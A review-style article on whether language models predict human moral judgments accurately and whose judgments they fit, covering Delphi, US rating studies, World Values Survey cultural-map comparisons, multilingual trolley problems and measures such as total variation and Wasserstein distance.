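# Whose Moral Judgments Language Models Predict: Cultural and Demographic Skew

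## What it means to predict a moral judgment

Predicting a moral judgment means saying in advance what a person or group will call right or wrong. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can do this because they learn from vast amounts of text in which people often praise, blame or excuse somebody. Psychologists can use these predictions because asking a model costs less than running a survey. Some writers on AI safety would go further and use them in place of people's own judgments wherever a machine needs a standard of good conduct.

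The proposal addresses an old problem. People recognise good and bad conduct easily enough, but nobody has managed to write down the standard they use. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, gave the example of asking a genie to move your mother further from the centre of a burning building. The genie throws her out of the building, which grants the wish, but you also wanted her unhurt, along with many other things you did not think to list. The Institute's technical agenda later compared the problem to recognising cats in photographs, where a program can learn from examples a rule that no programmer can write.

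Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) argues that language models have already learned much of the rule. In Barnett's view, OpenAI's GPT-4 could tell good outcomes from bad about as well as an ordinary person. People could therefore ask a later model whether an outcome is good or bad and use its answers as a "human value function", a rule that assigns a value to any outcome. Barnett claimed only that people would have such a function to give a machine, not that the machine would care about it. People must also be able to read the model's judgments, because a system that understood human values only privately could lie or stay silent.

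*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review of 94 papers on aligning AI with human values, found that most of them never define values and use "preferences" as a stand-in. The review also observed that researchers are already replacing human annotators with models.

Barnett's proposal measures a model against the average human. Which humans are included in the average hardly matters for judgments about gratuitous cruelty, but it matters a great deal for judgments about divorce, abortion or a mother's full-time job. A model that predicts Swedes' judgments well might predict Egyptians' badly. So the proposal must also specify whose judgments the model is supposed to predict and include a test of whether it does.

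### Verdict, persona and forecast

A researcher can ask a model for its own moral judgment, ask it to answer in the role of a described person, or ask it to forecast what people would say. Studies often report the results of all three as "predictions".

Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) used all three kinds of prompt in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*. To get the model's own verdict, they gave it a short scenario and asked for a rating from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical), without mentioning other people. For role-play (also called persona prompting), they told the model that it was a specific survey participant and listed that participant's sex, age, country, education, employment, religion and place of living. For forecasting, they described a sample of people who had answered the question and asked the model to estimate the sample's mean, its standard deviation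 or the probability of each response.

A model has to state a fact about people when it forecasts their moral judgments, but not when it gives its own verdict. Researchers can still treat that verdict as a prediction by comparing it with human ratings. Dillion and colleagues did this and found that the model's verdicts closely track average American judgments. A close match is informative, but it doesn't show what the same model would output if asked about public opinion. People's own verdicts can also differ from their forecasts. For example, a committed vegetarian can tell you quite accurately what most diners think of eating beef.

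Researchers sometimes use the same label for different requests. Repeated sampling, for example, means asking a model the same question many times and treating the answers as if a population had given them. In the American half of their study, Dillion and colleagues repeatedly asked the model for its own rating. In the international half, they repeatedly asked it to answer as "one randomly selected participant" from a named country. Both methods are called repeated sampling, even though the second asks the model to play a role.

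Personas also vary in how much information they give the model. Most consist of a few demographic facts. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) provided more, using data from 132 people who had each decided 40 cases of which patient should receive a kidney. The model was given 20 of a person's decisions and had to predict the other 20 "as if" it were that person. The study used past decisions because written personas require detailed information about the user, may leave out too much, and may not be followed faithfully by the model.

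A model's answer to a plain question of fact should not depend on which kind of request it gets. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, give the example of whether a 20-year-old woman in the United States is old enough to drive. A model should give the same answer whether it is playing the woman, talking to her or being asked about her. On questions of value the answers may differ, and in their tests the wording did change them. Their persona prompt reads "Answer as if you are from" a given country, and their forecasting prompt asks how someone from that country would answer. They also tested a prompt in which the user merely mentions a home country. Whether a model should adjust its moral answers to that remark is disputable, and they take no position on it.

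Predicting what people will judge to be right also differs from predicting what they will do. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) gave six models versions of a dilemma in which someone witnesses a crime committed by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. The researchers asked whether it is right to report the crime, whether people do report it, and whether "you" report it. When the offender was a best friend burgling a house, OpenAI's o3-mini answered that reporting was right but that people would not do it. Across all versions, the models' answers about their own conduct were closer to their verdicts on what is right than to their predictions of what people do. Asking what people would do therefore does not measure what they would condemn.

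### How a model produces an answer

A language model takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. A program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how the program picks. At zero it always picks the most likely token, and at higher settings it picks less likely tokens more often. Dillion and colleagues set the temperature to 1 when they repeated each question 500 times to sample the answers, and to 0 when they asked for a forecast.

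The probabilities come from training, which has two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, developers produce a base model by adjusting the model until it continues existing text well. Given a survey question, a base model continues it the way documents containing such a question tend to continue. Its answers therefore depend on what people have written, and they reflect people who write a lot in languages well represented online more than people who do not.

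Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), students build a chatbot by pretraining a model and then using supervised finetuning on example conversations. Commercial developers usually also reward the answers that human or automated raters prefer. These raters judge whether an answer is good, so a model gets little reward for giving a minority view in proportion to the share of people who hold it. Post-training can therefore put nearly all the probability on one reply.

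If a model calls an act acceptable in 97 of 100 samples, that figure measures how strongly the model favours that reply. For it to also estimate how many people would give that reply, something in the request or the training must make it do so.

### WEIRD societies and the World Values Survey

Well before language models arrived, psychology had a problem with whose judgments it studied. In *The weirdest people in the world?*, Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) reviewed comparative evidence from across the behavioural sciences and objected to the habit of drawing broad conclusions about human beings from Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic (WEIRD) societies. They also found that people from these societies were frequent outliers on subjects as different as visual perception, fairness and moral reasoning, and so were a poor basis for generalising about everyone else.

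Baumard and Sperber (2010), in *Weird people, yes but also weird experiments?*, accepted the complaint about sampling but warned that people in different places may respond differently to an economic game because they understand the situation differently. The underlying psychology may vary less than the results suggest. Similarly, a gap between two countries' answers to a moral survey question may partly reflect differences in how people read the question.

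Researchers who test a model against many societies need comparable answers from all of them, and they usually use the World Values Survey. The survey has run in waves since 1981, in more than 120 countries with almost 90 percent of the world's population, according to *World Values Survey (WVS)*, a page from the University of Michigan's Center for Political Studies. Much of the work on language models relies on the seventh wave, which ran from 2017 to 2022. An eighth began in January 2024. Combined with its European sister survey, the seventh wave has answers from more than 156,000 people in 92 countries or regions, according to the European Values Study's *New dataset versions*. The survey's organisers aim for nationally representative samples and require a common core questionnaire in the local language. Older waves relied on face-to-face interviews.

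The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel condensed the answers to the World Values Survey into a map with two axes. *Values Change the World*, the survey's brochure on its first five waves, describes the map in some detail.

- **Traditional to secular-rational values.** Near the traditional end, religion matters a great deal, people stress deference to authority and the ties between parents and children, and they reject divorce, abortion, euthanasia and suicide. Secular-rational societies lean the other way on each.
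- **Survival to self-expression values.** Near the survival end, economic and physical security come first. Near the other, people give priority to well-being, gender equality, a say in public decisions, and tolerance of foreigners and of gay men and lesbians.

The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) reports that populations tend to move towards the map's secular, self-expressive corner as they become richer and better educated. It also calls this shift a "moral progression", which is a judgment about the values rather than a measurement. A researcher can give a language model the same questionnaire and place it on the map as if it were a country, to see which societies are nearest.

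According to the brochure, the map's two axes account for more than 70 percent of the variation between countries on key questions. But the map plots each country as a single point computed from averages, so it doesn't show how much a country's citizens disagree.

### Average, majority and spread

A researcher who has chosen which people to predict must also choose what to predict about them. One option is the mean, or average, of their answers. Another is the modal answer, which is the most common one. A third is the response distribution, the share of the group that gives each possible answer, from which the researcher can calculate the other two.

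The mean can badly misrepresent a group's views on a contested question. If half the group rates an act −4 and half rates it 4, the mean is 0, or "morally neutral", a rating nobody gave. Correlations between means also hide consistent differences in harshness. A model that rated every act two points more harshly than people do would still correlate perfectly with them, because correlation measures only whether the ratings rise and fall together.

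Comparing whole distributions takes a different kind of measure. Total variation distance is the share of answers that would have to change to turn one distribution into the other. With *p* and *q* for the two shares giving answer *i*, it equals

½ Σ |*pᵢ* − *qᵢ*|

and runs from 0, a perfect match, to 1, no overlap at all. On the American scenarios of Dillion and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5 correlated at 0.97 with the average human ratings, while its repeated samples stood at an average total variation distance of 0.54 from the human distributions.

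Total variation distance treats all wrong answers alike, so it loses information when the answers have an order. If a tenth of a group moves from "strongly agree" to "agree" on a five-point scale, the total variation distance is 0.10, and it is still 0.10 if the same tenth moves to "strongly disagree" instead. Wasserstein distance, also called earth mover's distance, multiplies each share by the number of steps it moves, which gives 0.10 and 0.40. Dividing by the largest possible number of steps, here four, puts the measure on a scale from 0 to 1. Wedgwood and colleagues use this normalized version for ordered answers and total variation distance for unordered ones.

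The dispersion ratio measures only spread. It is the standard deviation of the model's answers divided by that of the human answers, so 1 means the spreads match and 0 means the model's answers never vary. A model whose answers vary as much as the human answers still scores 1 even if their average is wrong.

An invented example shows how the measures behave. In country A, 60 percent of people call an act acceptable, and in country B, 30 percent do. One model answers "acceptable" 97 percent of the time for either country, and another splits its answers evenly.

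| | Distance from A | Distance from B | Majority matched | Dispersion ratio, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% "acceptable" | 0.37 | 0.67 | A only | 0.35 and 0.37 |
| 50% "acceptable" | 0.10 | 0.20 | neither | 1.02 and 1.09 |

With only two possible answers, total variation and Wasserstein distance are equal, so one column per country is enough. The first model has both faults that critics allege. Its predictions fit country A better than country B (skew), and its answers vary about a third as much as people's do (flattening). It would still serve anyone who wanted only A's majority view. The evenly split model is much closer to the distribution of answers in both countries, but it doesn't show what most people in either country think.

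A test that takes a single reply from a model treats that reply as a distribution with all its weight on one option. Even the best possible reply for country A, "acceptable", is therefore 0.40 away from the 60–40 split, and a 50–50 prediction would be closer. Wedgwood and colleagues score one reply per question and condition this way, so part of the distance they report comes from the public's own disagreement, which no single reply could remove.

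The even split also has the lowest total distance possible for a model that gives both countries the same answer. Its two distances add up to 0.30, which is the distance between A and B. A model can get a lower total only by giving different answers for the two countries, about 60 percent for A and 30 percent for B.

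## The view that models already predict human moral judgment well

Language models now give moral ratings that closely follow Americans' average ratings. This result is the main argument for trusting their predictions, and researchers have obtained it with several models and with scenarios written specially for the test. An earlier system came close in 2021, but only after training on more than a million moral judgments.

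### Delphi

*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) introduced Delphi, a program that predicts how people will judge everyday conduct. A user types a short description of an act and gets a verdict such as "it's rude". The team, mostly from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, put a demonstration online, and the public sent it more than four million queries.

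The researchers built Delphi by training an existing language model further on the Commonsense Norm Bank, 1.7 million judgments they compiled from four earlier datasets. They took the approach from the philosopher John Rawls, who suggested in 1951 that one could find patterns in people's moral thinking by collecting their verdicts on many particular cases. Delphi's judgments came from online crowd workers, most of them educated white Americans.

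On judgments held out from training, Delphi matched the crowd workers' verdict 92.8 percent of the time, compared with 60.2 percent for OpenAI's GPT-3. Delphi also handled changes of context. Its output was "it's wrong" for killing a bear, "it's okay" for killing a bear to save a child, and "it's wrong" for killing a bear to please a child.

GPT-4 later scored 79.5 percent on the same material without special training, according to *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025). The comparison favours Delphi, which was trained on judgments from the same pool as the test, while the general models had to infer those raters' standards. GPT-3's score rose to 82.8 percent when its prompt included examples. Delphi reached 86.9 percent when trained on a thousandth of the data, fewer than 2,000 judgments. Both results suggest that the underlying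 language models had already learned much of the pattern and needed only a little prompting or training to express it as verdicts.

However, Delphi's accuracy applied to a particular group of people. It classified eating with the left hand in India as normal, although many people there consider it unclean and offensive. Jiang and colleagues therefore describe Delphi as a predictor of American participants' judgments.

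### Average ratings in the United States

General-purpose models soon appeared to predict moral judgments well without special training. In *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (2023), Danica Dillion, Niket Tandon, Yuling Gu and Kurt Gray compared GPT-3.5's ratings of moral scenarios with those of Americans and found a correlation of 0.95. The scenarios ranged from yelling at a server to harming another person, and the correlation held across ages and genders.

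The figure may be that high because the scenarios came from published psychology studies and may have been in GPT-3.5's training data, perhaps along with people's ratings. Dillion and colleagues checked this in their 2026 test. They rewrote 72 of the earlier scenarios, changing how much the act helps or harms, how vulnerable the person affected is, or whether the agent meant it. They then collected ratings from 727 people who matched the US population on ethnicity, gender and age, and compared the average ratings with the models' verdicts.

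Across all 144 scenarios, the correlations ranged from 0.93 for GPT-3.5 to 0.97 for GPT-5. They were 0.97 or 0.98 on the old scenarios and between 0.89 and 0.95 on the new ones. Familiarity with the old scenarios may help a little, but the models do more than repeat ratings they have seen.

*Large language models do not simulate human psychology* (2025) reported a much worse result. Schröder and colleagues rewrote 30 of the 2023 scenarios to change their meaning while keeping nearly the same words, and the models' ratings matched people's less well. Dillion and colleagues reply that some of the rewrites make little sense, such as "Person X rescued a tree from an injured kitten". They collected fresh ratings of these scenarios and found that the rewriting increased the models' average error by 1.08 points. Participants also found the rewrites more confusing and disagreed more about them. After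 the researchers adjusted for both, the increase was 0.44 points, too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

That reply is only partly convincing. With just 30 pairs of scenarios, the adjusted result is also compatible with a gap of about one point. And adjusting for human disagreement could hide a weakness if models do worse on scenarios where people disagree.

### Family values in 32 countries

To test models beyond the United States, Dillion and colleagues used the International Social Survey Programme, which surveys nationally representative samples of at least 1,000 adults per country. They asked two models to predict the average answer in each of 32 countries to 36 questions about family and gender roles. The data came out in August 2025, after both models' training had ended, so the models could not have memorised these answers, though they may have learned from earlier rounds of the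 same survey.

The forecasts correlated with the real averages at 0.60 for GPT-4.1 and 0.50 for Meta's Llama 3.3. Most of the fall from 0.97 must have causes other than moving beyond the United States, because the correlations on these questions were only 0.69 and 0.61 for the United States alone. The researchers used different models in this test and asked them for forecasts instead of verdicts. The questions were also more alike than rescuing someone and hurting them are, which by itself lowers a correlation.

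The models' accuracy varied by country, but not in the order expected from a simple Western skew. In the table, "error" is the mean squared error, the average squared gap between the forecast and real averages, so lower is better.

| | GPT-4.1 error | GPT-4.1 correlation | Llama 3.3 error | Llama 3.3 correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.61 |
| Italy | 0.26 | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
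| Sweden | 0.31 | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.75 |
| South Africa | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| India | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| Denmark | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.37 | 0.72 |
| France | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Japan | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.64 | 0.13 |

GPT-4.1's prediction error was lowest for the United States, Italy, Hungary, Sweden and Germany, and highest for Japan, Greece, France, Taiwan and Denmark. Llama's was lowest for India and South Africa, followed by the United States, Switzerland and Italy, and highest for Japan, Slovenia, Finland, France and the Philippines. Rich Western democracies appeared at both ends of the rankings, with the United States among the best predicted and France, Denmark and Finland among the worst.

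The ranking of countries also depends on the measure. When the 32 countries are ranked by GPT-4.1's error, from lowest to highest, Denmark comes 28th and South Africa sixth, yet the correlation is higher for Denmark. GPT-4.1 predicted fairly well which statements Danes would agree with more than others, but it was often wrong about how much they would agree.

These results suggest that models don't simply predict Western countries better than all others, but they don't show that models predict every society equally well. The 32 countries include only one in Africa and none that are Arab or Latin American, and the questions cover a single area of life. The results also depend on how the model is asked. When the researchers had Llama play individual participants, it matched Icelanders and Germans much better than Indians and South Africans.

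### What a high correlation can hide

Most moral scenarios in these tests are easy. Almost everyone approves of rescuing a child and condemns torturing a dog. If a model can tell such cases apart, its predictions will correlate highly with human judgments even if it gets the hard cases wrong.

Suppose a test has 100 scenarios. Forty are cruel acts that people rate −3.5 on average, and forty are kind acts that they rate 3.5. The other twenty are contested, with ten averaging 1 and ten averaging −1. A model matches people exactly on the eighty clear cases but gets every contested case backwards, answering −1 where people average 1 and 1 where they average −1. All the ratings average zero, so the correlation is

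(80 × 3.5² − 20 × 1²) / (80 × 3.5² + 20 × 1²) = 960 / 1000 = 0.96

That lies between the real figures for GPT-3.5 and GPT-5. Those models' correlations therefore can't rule out that they get contested cases backwards, though they don't show it either.

Some direct evidence suggests that models do worse on contested cases. When Dillion and colleagues pooled their scenarios with Schröder's, each extra point in the standard deviation of people's ratings was associated with about one extra point of model error. Some of this is noise, because an average of widely scattered ratings is less certain. Still, a model that errs most where people disagree is least reliable on the questions people would most want it to predict.

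Correlation also depends heavily on how far apart the cases are. GPT-3.5 typically missed Americans' average ratings by about 1.4 points (the square root of its mean squared error) on a scale 8 points long, or 17 percent of its length. On the family questions, GPT-4.1 typically missed by 0.66 points on a five-point scale, or 16 percent of its length. These percentages are almost equal, yet one model's correlation is 0.93 and the other's is 0.60.

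Even the lower figure can overstate a model's accuracy. The published correlations, regression slopes and errors imply that the real country averages on the family questions had a standard deviation of about 0.64. Guessing the overall average, 2.86, for every question in every country would therefore have produced about as much error as GPT-4.1's predictions did. GPT-4.1's predictions did partly track which averages were higher, but they exaggerated the differences enough to cancel that advantage. Llama had the lower correlation but did somewhat better than the constant guess.

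Matthew Grizzard, a communication researcher at Ohio State University, made a similar complaint about American ratings. His team compared ratings from two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o, with the average ratings of 940 people on 60 situations. According to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), the correlations were high, but the models' ratings differed clearly from people's in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts more favorably than people did, and bad acts more harshly. One model used only nine distinct scores and the other sixteen, while the human averages took 57 different values, so the models often gave the same score to acts that people rated differently.

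Newer models may have improved on this. Dillion and colleagues found that GPT-5's ratings were, on average, neither harsher nor more lenient than people's. But an average can hide the fault Grizzard's team described, because ratings that are too high for good acts and too low for bad ones cancel out. GPT-5's ratings were still typically off by about one point. When the researchers randomly split their human raters into two halves, the average ratings of the two groups differed by only 0.23 points on average. Qwen-3-32B, a much cheaper open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, had little more than half of GPT-5's squared error, though its correlation with people's ratings was no higher.

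A model could predict the average moral judgment perfectly without predicting who disagrees with it. Suppose a fifth of Americans condemn an act that the rest accept. The average is the same whether those who condemn it are spread across the population or all belong to one church, but anyone writing a policy on the act would want to know which is true.

Many other tests share these limits. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate language models' ethical competence and found that existing tests mainly check whether a model matches human verdicts on carefully chosen scenarios.

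### The same verdict for different reasons

People can agree that an act is wrong but disagree about why. A test that records only verdicts does not show this difference, so two recent studies asked people and models about their reasons or about the motives they saw in others.

Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, collected verdicts and reasons from human annotators and seven models on 500 short cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each matched the annotators' majority verdict in 88 or 89 percent of cases. This is a strong result because the annotators agreed with one another only 88 percent of the time.

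The models' reasons matched the annotators' less well. In one case, a driver says he need not pay cash at a toll booth because he stole the car. Every annotator and every model rejected the excuse, but two of the three annotators classed it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, while all the models classed it as morally wrong. Across the excuses, annotators chose "irrelevant" most often, at 38 percent, while the three leading models chose "morally wrong" 57 percent of the time. Annotators also cited broken promises more often than the models did.

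A mismatch between the reasons people and models choose matters less if people also disagree with one another about reasons. For everyday wrongs, Machidon and colleagues let annotators choose several principles per case, then measured the overlap between two sets of choices as the number of principles in both divided by the number in either. Two annotators overlapped by 0.42 on average, and an annotator and a model by 0.35, so much of the mismatch between people and models reflects ordinary variation among people. Overlap among the three leading models was much higher, at 0.69. All the human figures come from five annotators with a Central European background, so they are weak evidence about people in general. A model's stated reasons also may not be what produced its verdict.

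The second study, Wu and Dreher's *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026), used larger human samples but a single story. In the story, a doctor learns that a colleague has billed an insurer for treatment he didn't provide. The doctor either keeps quiet or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Two groups, of 125 and 742 people, had rated the doctor's character and motives in an earlier German study, and Wu and Dreher put the same questions to five models.

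In the comparison with the smaller group, correlations between the models' average character ratings and people's ranged from 0.90 to 0.95. Correlations this high are easy to get with only four versions of the story. Llama-3.1-8B reached 0.92 even though it rated the doctor who kept quiet and the one who went to the newspaper almost identically, at 4.09 and 4.08 on a six-point scale.

People and models differed most clearly in how they rated the doctor's motives. People rated his wish to help others no higher when he reported the fraud than when he kept quiet, but every model rated it higher, by 0.65 to 3.52 points. People also rated his hostility 0.66 points higher when he reported the fraud, while the models' hostility ratings rose less or fell. Wu and Dreher conclude that the models rated whistleblowers as kinder and less spiteful than people did.

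This need not matter to a researcher who only wants to predict how people will rate familiar acts. It is a problem for Barnett's proposal to use a model's verdicts as a human value function, because that function would have to work on cases nobody has rated, including ones where reasons that usually occur together do not. The whistleblower study suggests how it might fail. People who thought the doctor wanted to harm a colleague tended to rate his character lower, and this link was weaker in four of the five models. Such models might overrate the character of someone who does the right thing out of spite.

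## The view that models fit Western countries best

Studies that compare language models' answers to moral and social questions with surveys from dozens of countries usually find the closest match in rich Western countries. Dillion and colleagues did not find this pattern across their 32 countries, but their sample included only one African country and no Arab ones, and wider comparisons find some of the largest gaps in those regions.

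Many of the wider comparisons also measure how closely a model's own answers resemble people's answers, rather than how well it predicts them. The early studies mostly asked a model questions without naming a country, then looked for the country whose people answered most like it. A model whose own answers are closest to those of Swedes could still predict Nigerians' answers well when asked about them.

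### The first comparisons

In *Which Humans?* (2023), Atari, Xue and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT the questions from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question, roughly the size of a national sample. They then compared GPT's answers with those of 94,278 people in 65 nations on 262 variables. A cluster analysis, which groups populations by how similar their answers are, placed GPT closest to the United States and Uruguay. The next nearest group included Canada, Great Britain, Australia, Germany and the Netherlands. Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan were among the farthest away.

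In their main test, they correlated GPT's answers with the average human answers in each country across all the questions, giving each country a score for resemblance to GPT. They then correlated those scores with an existing measure of cultural distance from the United States, available for 49 of the countries. The correlation was −.70, so the more a country's culture differed from America's, the less GPT's answers resembled its people's. Cultural distance accounts for about half of the variation in resemblance (.70² = .49).

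GPT's resemblance to a country's people correlated even more strongly with the country's wealth and development than with its similarity to the United States. The correlation was .85 for both the United Nations' Human Development Index and income per person on a logarithmic scale. However, GPT's responses were not typical of Western populations. On two of the statistical dimensions that summarise how countries differ, GPT was an outlier among all the human populations.

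Atari and colleagues also asked GPT to list ways an average person might describe themselves. People in WEIRD societies tend to mention personal traits, while people elsewhere more often mention family ties and social roles. GPT described the average person the way people in WEIRD societies describe themselves, although most people do not live in those societies. Its lean toward WEIRD societies therefore affected its predictions about people in general as well as the answers it gave for itself.

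Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic compared whole distributions of answers instead of averages. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, they assembled GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 questions from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center's international polls. They compared the probability that one of Anthropic's models gave to each option with the share of each country's respondents who chose it. Their similarity score is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two distributions, so identical distributions score 1 and the score falls as they diverge.

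Without further instructions, the model gave answers most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Even so, its answers sometimes differed widely from theirs. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, the model gave the economy a probability of about 1 percent, while 41 percent of Americans, 49 percent of Turks and 83 percent of Russians chose it.

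Durmus and colleagues then asked the model how someone from a given country would respond, and its answers moved towards that country's, sometimes much too far. About 31 percent of both Russians and Americans call sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable. The model gave that answer a probability of 0.8 percent by default and 73.9 percent when asked about Russians. For Russians, it gave "morally acceptable" a probability of only 0.5 percent, although 42 percent of them choose it. The model exaggerated Russian disapproval and implied a difference from Americans that the surveys do not show for this answer.

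### The models on the cultural map

In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (later extended to GPT-4o), Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) placed five OpenAI models on the Inglehart–Welzel map. They used data for 107 countries and territories and the ten survey questions that generate the map. Their prompt told the model it was "an average human being", and for all but the oldest model they averaged the answers over ten variations on that phrase, such as "typical person" and "world citizen".

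All five models leaned towards self-expression values. GPT-4o was closest to Finland, at 0.20 units, and farthest from Jordan, at 4.10 units. Libya and Ghana were nearly as far away.

Tao and colleagues then repeated the questions for every country, telling the model that it was born and lived there. This cut GPT-4o's average distance by about a third and improved the match for 71 percent of countries and territories. For the rest, the match did not improve or got worse. The countries where it worsened most were mainly European ones that the model had matched well by default.

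| | GPT-4o's distance, no country named | Distance, country named |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all countries | 2.42 | 1.57 |
| Jordan | 4.10 | 0.36 |
| Taiwan | 2.40 | 3.94 |
| Luxembourg | 0.59 | 2.72 |
| Switzerland | 0.45 | 2.48 |
| Finland | 0.20 | 2.43 |

GPT-4o matched Finns closely when the prompt didn't mention Finland, but poorly when told to answer as a Finn. The reverse was true for Jordanians. Testing whether a model can predict a country's judgments requires naming the country, because the model's default position is a poor guide. The map is also a coarse test because it reduces ten answers to two coordinates, so errors on individual questions can cancel out.

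*Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026), a follow-up on models with publicly downloadable weights, found the same Western-leaning default and the same partial correction. Using software to search for better prompts improved the average match for some models, but the match remained poor for some countries.

### Trolley problems in 107 languages

Evidence from the Moral Machine fits the Western pattern much less well. In this online experiment, people made about 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) compares these decisions with the choices of 19 language models, using the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents. The researchers wrote 460 dilemmas in English, translated them into 107 languages with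 Google Translate, and gave each to the models with the two options in both orders.

The dilemmas measure six preferences: for humans over pets, more lives over fewer, women over men, the young over the old, the fit over the unfit, and people of high social status over people of low status. Each preference is the share of cases in which the favoured side is spared. With *hᵢ* for people's preference and *mᵢ* for the model's, the misfit is

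√ Σ (*hᵢ* − *mᵢ*)²

and runs from 0 to √6, or about 2.45. A misfit of 0.6 corresponds to a typical gap of about 24 percentage points on each preference. Only three of the 19 models, all from Meta's Llama 3 family, scored better than that overall.

Jin and colleagues tested whether models do worse in less widely spoken languages. For most models, misfit did not correlate significantly with the number of speakers. The best-fitting model, Llama 3.1 70B, scored as follows.

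| Language | Misfit |
|---|---|
| Luxembourgish | 0.37 |
| Chinese | 0.38 |
| Hindi | 0.51 |
| Arabic | 0.54 |
| English | 0.58 |
| Icelandic | 0.58 |
| Spanish | 0.68 |

The model fit Chinese speakers much better than Arabic or English speakers, and Arabic speakers slightly better than English speakers. Jin and colleagues also mapped how poorly the model fit each country and found no strong link with economic development, which is hard to reconcile with the correlation of .85 that Atari and colleagues found.

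Several features of the test may explain the disagreement. The Moral Machine's respondents were volunteers on a website, and such volunteers may be more alike across countries than the general population is. Jin and colleagues had to infer countries from languages, so they used the same Spanish answers for both Spain and Mexico. Much of the misfit also came from models that chose the same side nearly every time. GPT-4o mini, the worst-fitting of the 19 models, always saved humans over pets. Such uniform choices raise the misfit in every language and can hide smaller cultural differences.

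The subject matter may be more important than any of these. Trolley problems are about whose life to save. They do not involve religion, homosexuality, abortion or respect for authority, which the ten questions behind the cultural map all cover. A model could lean heavily towards Western views on those subjects and show little of that leaning when choosing whether to save a boy or an old man.

### Tests from 2026

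Newer studies have tested a wider range of models, varied the language and asked directly for forecasts. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the map test with twelve models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers. Ten answered enough questions to be placed on the map, all in the self-expressive half. AceGPT-7B, the only model built for Arabic speakers, could not be placed because it refused to answer the question on national pride.

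The models differed much more on religion and authority. Four of the ten, including GPT-4o mini and the French model Mistral-7B, fell on the traditional side of the map. Being both self-expressive and traditional puts them closer to Latin America than to Protestant Europe, which may help explain why Uruguay and other South American countries were among the nearest in the earlier studies. "Western" is therefore a loose description of what these models share, since only the lean towards self-expression appears in all of them. Their exact positions are also uncertain, because changing the tone of the prompt moved one model by 2.4 units.

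Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, tested whether a model expresses the values of a user's country when the user writes in their own language. They chose 13 acts, from dodging a bus fare to abortion and political violence, that the World Values Survey and its European counterpart ask about in identical words. Respondents rate each act from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). The researchers asked GPT-4o mini the same questions in the languages that interviewers had used in each country, repeating each question ten times. For countries with several survey languages, they averaged the scores by language, weighting Canada's 77 percent English and 23 percent French.

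The model's answers varied considerably between languages, but the variation did not match the differences between countries. The answers were closest to public opinion in English-speaking and Western European countries. Western and non-Western countries were also closer together in the model's answers than in the surveys, while distances within each group were mostly the same or slightly larger.

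The method itself causes some of this loss. Argentina, Bolivia, Chile and Colombia were all surveyed only in Spanish, so the model gives all four the same score. No amount of training could fix this, because the language alone doesn't show which country a person lives in.

The skew also depended on the subject. GPT-4o mini condemned tax cheating, bribery, fare dodging and false benefit claims almost without exception in every language. It was stricter than most populations, Western and non-Western alike. The compression came mainly from homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex, where the answers in all languages clustered around values typical of Western countries. Vicario and colleagues state at one point that the model was more restrictive on these subjects than people outside the West, which is hard to reconcile with the clustering because Westerners are more accepting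 of them. People in most countries reject political violence, but the model's answers were often more permissive and differed more between languages than the survey answers did between countries.

The largest test of moral forecasts also found a skew. In *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (2026), Aliah Zewail, Alexandra Figueroa, Jesse Graham and Mohammad Atari asked models how the average person in each of 48 countries would answer a standard questionnaire. The questionnaire covers six moral concerns: care, equality, proportionality (rewarding people according to merit), loyalty, authority and purity. The researchers compared the models' estimates with the answers of 90,802 people, weighted to match each country's mix of ages and sexes.

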